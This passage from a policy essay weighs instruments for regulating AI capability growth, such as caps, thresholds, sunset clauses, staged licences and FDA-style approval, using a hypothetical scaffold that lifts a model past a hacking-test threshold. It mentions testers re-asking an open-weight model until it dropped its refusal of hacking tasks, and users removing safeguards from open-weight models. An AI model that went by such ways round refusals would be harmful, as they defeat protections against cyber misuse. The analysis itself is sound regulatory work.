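A policy chosen for the worst case may be too strict in ordinary cases. In a later version of the 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that such a policy loses little if the regulator learns quickly, and that the alternatives can perform arbitrarily badly if it learns slowly. The second claim holds only if the harm from a bad technology outgrows the benefit of a good one indefinitely. They accept that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but think it suits technologies that could cause rare disasters.

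The assumption that scale never falls is also too pessimistic for an AI model on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone within days of its release. A regulator that could order a recall could probably allow faster growth than is optimal in the economic model. The assumption fits open-weight models better, but a cap on those could apply only to the decision to publish them.

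Going slowly also gives people time to build defences, as software companies did with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Koh and Sanguanmoo left this out of their main model to focus on learning, but they write that the speed limit remains the best policy if a harmful technology can become safe over time and does so more slowly at a larger scale.

### Where regulators use caps already

Drug trials come closest to this design. The FDA lets a company test a drug on progressively larger groups, and either the company or the agency can stop the trials. Koh and Sanguanmoo call drugs "transparently learnable" because researchers know how to run a trial and interpret its result. They class AI as opaque because nobody is sure what testing one generation of models shows about the next. The cap on patients also ends when the FDA approves the drug, usually before anyone discovers a misuse.

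Financial regulators have used "regulatory sandboxes", which let a firm try an unapproved product within limits on customers, deposits or time. By 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had one. One critic, cited by Koh and Sanguanmoo, argues that some regulators became sponsors of the firms they admitted, which helped harmful products such as predatory loans spread. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, subsidies below the cap do similar damage because a subsidised company has less reason to stop when it learns bad news.

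The first bills to propose speed limits for AI mostly target development. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that one bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can devote to using AI to improve AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent checkers would verify monthly safety reports.

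Koh and Sanguanmoo propose something close to a hard cap that officials revise every quarter. But a cap set as a share of a company's computing lets the company do more of the capped work whenever it buys more computers, unless officials lower the percentage. It also would not address hazardous uses that users find in models already on sale.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's comparison of the federal bills. Its sponsors do not mention these limits in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but they describe an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Unlike that power, a speed limit applies before there is evidence of danger.

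### What the models leave out

In all these models, the absence of bad news is evidence of safety. This is a poor assumption when the people who find a hazardous use want to keep it secret. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a company that knows more than its regulator, but not for users who know more than both. Suppose the first tenth of users in the example are certain to find the hazard but hide it half the time. If they report nothing, the regulator takes this as proof of safety and releases the model to everyone. Its payoff averages −0.2 + 0.9 − 0.05 × 29 = −0.75, instead of the 0.7 it expected. Attackers would also have a reason to wait, because the regulator raises the cap after a trial with no reported harm.

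The economic models assume a single regulator whose rules cover everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat a race between companies as one reason companies take too much risk, but leave international coordination to later work. If a foreign company publishes a comparable open-weight model, people can download it whatever the domestic cap is, and a country that holds back its own companies loses some of the benefit without avoiding all of the harm. That country may learn from the other's experience, but by then the hazardous use may have reached it too.

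A speed limit also needs a measure of speed. Economists can represent the scale of a technology with a single number, and drug regulators can count patients or pills. For AI, a regulator could measure the number of users, computing power or scores on capability tests, and any of these can change without the others. In AISI's cyber tests, performance improved with larger token budgets, and a cap on the number of users would not have prevented that. A cap on each user's tokens would limit such gains, but users could still do more with the same tokens by writing a better scaffold.

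## The four instruments tested on one AI capability found after release

Whichever instrument regulators choose, they can act only on what they know at the time. In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a new model a hazard test, a set of tasks used as a proxy for a dangerous ability such as breaking into a company's network. The rules forbid the sale of any model that scores above 50%. This model scores 30%, and the developer puts it on general sale, running it on its own servers. Four months later somebody publishes a free scaffold, and the unchanged model scores 58% with it.

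The 28-point gain is only an illustration. It is the largest that Starace measured between scaffolds, on a test of general-assistant questions unrelated to hazards. Starace also compared existing scaffolds, so a developer that tried them all would have found the gain before release, whereas in the timeline nobody has written the scaffold by then. Still, a gain of this size is plausible. Starace cites a forecasting study in which better elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on software repair from 33% to 62%.

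### What happens, month by month

A developer with a 10-point safety margin holds back models that score above 40%. It releases this model, and the threshold gives nobody a reason to test it again. A 28-point margin would have stopped its release, along with that of every other model that scores above 22%.

Many of those other models would never improve so much. Suppose five models all score 30%, and each later gains as much as a different one of Starace's five models did between its worst and best scaffolds on the harder questions. Their scores rise to 36%, 47%, 52%, 56% and 58%. Under the 10-point margin, all five are released and three later cross the threshold. Under the 28-point margin, all five are held back, including two that would never cross it. If runs that failed because of a software fault count as wrong answers, the gains are smaller and none of the five goes above 50%, so the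 28-point margin holds back all five unnecessarily. A controlled experiment could not settle which way of counting is right, and a developer choosing a margin usually has less evidence.

Regulators may be able to trust rankings of models more than their scores. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the models in much the same order. If a new scaffold lifts one model past the threshold, regulators should quickly retest the models that used to score higher. Rankings may still change, because in Starace's own results the scaffold that split work between three roles helped Anthropic's models on the harder questions but not Google's or OpenAI's.

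How soon post-market surveillance finds the gain depends on who looks for it and when. A developer that runs its hazard test with popular new scaffolds every month would find the gain by month 5. A developer that waits for the six-monthly update in the EU's Code of Practice would find it in month 6, if it used the new scaffold. If nobody looks, the first sign may be an attack. The programmer who wrote the scaffold probably could not check whether it was dangerous, because testers keep hazard tests secret. AISI, for example, withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

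Public leaderboards would help only if the scaffold also improved scores on ordinary tasks, because one that improved only hacking might not appear on them. The timeline also assumes that the scaffold is public, which makes the regulators' task easier. If an attacker had written it and kept it private, only the developer's own logs could have revealed the gain.

A two-year sunset clause ends the permission to sell the model in month 24, twenty months after the scaffold appeared. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Shorter permissions reduce the delay. If a scaffold is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait until the next renewal is half the length of the permission, so 12 months for a two-year permission and six weeks for a three-month one. But a regulator supervising 30 models would have to decide 120 renewals a year with three-month permissions, compared with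 15 with two-year ones. Renewal also won't reveal the capability if the developer repeats its old test in its old scaffold.

Suppose a staged licence gives fifty selected organisations the model for six months, then opens access to everyone else if no problem appears. If somebody writes the scaffold for other models and publishes it in month 4, the selected users can try it on this one, and the regulator may learn of the gain before the wider release. But perhaps only an outsider with access to this model would write it. In that case no problem appears during the trial, the regulator opens access in month 6, and the scaffold appears in month 10, so the licence has delayed the problem by six months without revealing it.

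A duty to give notice of new uses, like the American rule for chemicals, would give the regulator another chance to find the hazard. Suppose that anyone who wants to offer a scaffold for a listed purpose, such as finding security flaws, must notify the regulator 90 days in advance. A company planning to publish in month 4 would have to file in month 1, and the regulator could run its secret hazard test before anyone else had the scaffold. Criminals and many hobbyists would not file. The duty would also apply to defenders, who build the same kind of tool.

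| Instrument | When somebody could act | How long everyone can use the scaffold with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a 10-point margin | Never, unless somebody retests | From month 4 onwards |
| Threshold with a 28-point margin | Month 0 | Not at all, because the model is not on sale |
| Surveillance with monthly checks | Month 5 | Up to 1 month |
| Surveillance with six-monthly checks | Month 6 | 2 months |
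| Two-year sunset | Month 24 | 20 months |
| Staged licence, and the first users find the gain | Month 4 to 6 | Not at all |
| Staged licence, and the first users miss it | After month 10 | From month 10 onwards |
| Notice of new uses, if the maker files | Month 1 | Not at all, if the regulator acts in time |

These times assume that the developer or regulator acts as soon as it learns of the capability, which is realistic for a model that runs on a company's own servers.

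### When nobody can recall the model

Suppose instead that the developer publishes the model's parameters in month 0. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the developer can then no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also remove or get round the safeguards that remain. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

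Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions. Removal does not affect copies people already have, and a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. In the timeline, surveillance would still detect the gain in month 5, but the regulator could do little except warn people. The sunset in month 24 could stop companies from offering the model but not individuals from running it.

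Nearly everything therefore depends on the decision to publish a model's parameters. A mistake there is much harder to correct than a mistake in selling access, so it makes sense to require a wider margin for publishing. If a model scored 30%, its developer could sell access with a 10-point margin but wait for better evidence before publishing the parameters.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took these steps in the same order in July 2026, but with only a short wait between them. It released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. Meanwhile, British and American government testers jointly examined the model, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that its hacking ability was well below that of the newest leading models. Eleven days is long enough to run existing tests but far too short to find a scaffold that takes four months to appear.

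A longer wait can delay useful work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models that have no commercial market. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose its examples to persuade. But small models like these would probably score close to zero on a test of hacking ability, so even a wide margin would not restrict them. It would mainly restrict the largest open-weight models. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

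Open-weight models can also undo the recall of a closed model by matching its capabilities. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

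The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, and Mozilla at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) puts the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in hacking that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

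Suppose the model in the timeline stays on its developer's servers, and the developer finds the gain and withdraws the model in month 5. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability appears between month 4 and month 7. If the scaffold works as well with that model, the withdrawal keeps the ability from the public for two months at most. Attackers may also pay less with the open-weight model. At list prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

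The lag does give regulators one advantage. If the open-weight model appears after month 4, testers can try the published scaffold on it before its parameters are public, and they would see a score near 58% instead of 30%. They would need access to the model before release, though, and many leading open-weight models come from China, where European and American regulators have little power over what companies publish.

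### An FDA for AI

Because only a decision before release can control an open-weight model, some people want a regulator to make that decision, as the FDA does for drugs. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he favoured an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI projects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for something like the FDA. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, called it "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

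*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the drug model would fit AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. The paper argues that this works for drugs because of conditions that people take for granted. A drug is a particular molecule made by a company the regulator knows. Specialists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure it. And it is hard to run a clinical trial or sell a medicine widely without anyone noticing.

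An AI model is a much less stable product than a drug. In the timeline, an approval granted in month 0 would still be valid in month 4, when the model could do far more. If the approval covered only the model in a named scaffold, developers and users would need a new approval for every change. Carpenter and Ezell add that regulators learn about a drug by pooling the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug. Reports about one model would be harder to pool if each user had built something different around it.

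Testers also tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even when a regulator knows what it wants tested, it may not get the results. Companies had promised 85 studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 (31%). American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing on that scale exists for AI.

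The objection about measurement has weakened since 2024, at least for hacking, because AISI can now watch a model attack a simulated network. The objection that the product keeps changing has strengthened, because people can now use newer models to write scaffolds for older ones.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI. They point out that the FDA took decades to acquire its powers. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory in 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, incident reports and shared testing methods, then add a veto once the tests were good enough to justify one. Carpenter and Ezell accept the drawback that society may not recover from the most severe harms in time to learn from them.

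The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the best case for approval before release. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that companies produce evidence when they cannot sell without it. Sachs made the same argument about precaution. Rich companies can treat fines as an ordinary cost, but they cannot ignore a regulator that can stop them from selling. AI Now also wants developers to show the benefits of their products, because nobody can weigh benefits against risks without evidence of both.

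This argument is stronger for benefits than for hazards. A drug company needs a good trial because a poor one may fail to show that its drug works. But an AI developer passes a hazard test by scoring low, so it gains nothing by finding a better scaffold. In the timeline, a developer that searched harder and found the gain itself would have lost the right to sell its model. Regulators could reduce this problem by making developers run hazard tests in the same scaffolds they use to show the model at its best, or by doing the testing themselves. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

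AI Now also found that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. The Makena case supports this, but the US government's order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models out of use immediately. A regulator that can withdraw a model that quickly in month 5 has less need to approve every hosted model in advance. AI Now's point about the moment of release still applies fully to open-weight models.

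AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks drug-style approval suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a model that has so many uses. A rule for applications would cover a company that sold the timeline's scaffold as a security product, but it would not stop somebody from posting the same code for free.

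### Beyond the model: scaffolds, cloud services and resilience

If the people who build scaffolds can create a hazard, regulators may need rules for them too. Goemans and colleagues call a case like the one in the timeline an elicitation failure: the developer could not discover before release what others would get the model to do. They would keep model tests but add duties for other people and companies.

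A company whose scaffold makes a model much more capable would share responsibility by testing the combination and adding safeguards. The model's developer would explain what its own tests had covered. Most products built on AI models add nothing dangerous, so regulators would have to pick out the few that do, which Goemans and colleagues admit is hard. Notice of new uses would give regulators a list to start from. In the United States, such duties might also face a constitutional challenge over free speech, a problem that AI Now raises for rules that apply before sale.

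Goemans and colleagues would also regulate organisations as a whole. A developer could have to do an extra review whenever it gave a model more time to reason or built a new scaffold. This would catch gains from the developer's own work, but in the timeline an outsider wrote the scaffold. They accept that such rules can become box-ticking, that company licences may favour existing firms, and that neither does much about open-weight models.

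Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that most people would need to run a large model, could watch for misuse in three ways:

- check who their customers are;
- scan some of what customers run for signs of particular dangers, such as work on a pathogen;
- look for unusual bursts of computing.

Each method is weak alone. Critics say identity checks conflict with privacy law, a company that rents out bare hardware usually cannot see what its customers do with it, and an attack that uses little computing causes no noticeable burst. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining the signals. If a filter detected suspicious content during a burst of computing, the cloud company could inspect that customer's records, unless it had already verified the customer as a security firm, for example. But they doubt that scanning on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially workable.

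They also propose identification for AI agents and limits on what agents may access. Identification could help investigators trace an attack to a company's product, but someone running an open-weight model at home could leave it out.

Goemans and colleagues argue that governments will be unprepared if they wait until tests of models have clearly failed, though critics may say that preparing now is premature and would leave regulators with too much to do. Most of the group work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if others shared its responsibilities, although Google is also a large cloud company and would have to carry out some of the new duties. Their case for preparing is sound, but there is little evidence that any particular measure would work. None of the rules for companies in the timeline would reliably stop an outsider who used a free scaffold with a downloaded model.

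The remaining option is to make the attack less harmful, which Goemans and colleagues call societal resilience. In biology, for example, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order whichever model or scaffold the customer used. In computer security, resilience mostly means fixing flaws before attackers use them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models before everyone else has something similar. Four to seven months is a short time to prepare, since many maintainers of open-source software could not keep up with the flaws that Project Glasswing found.
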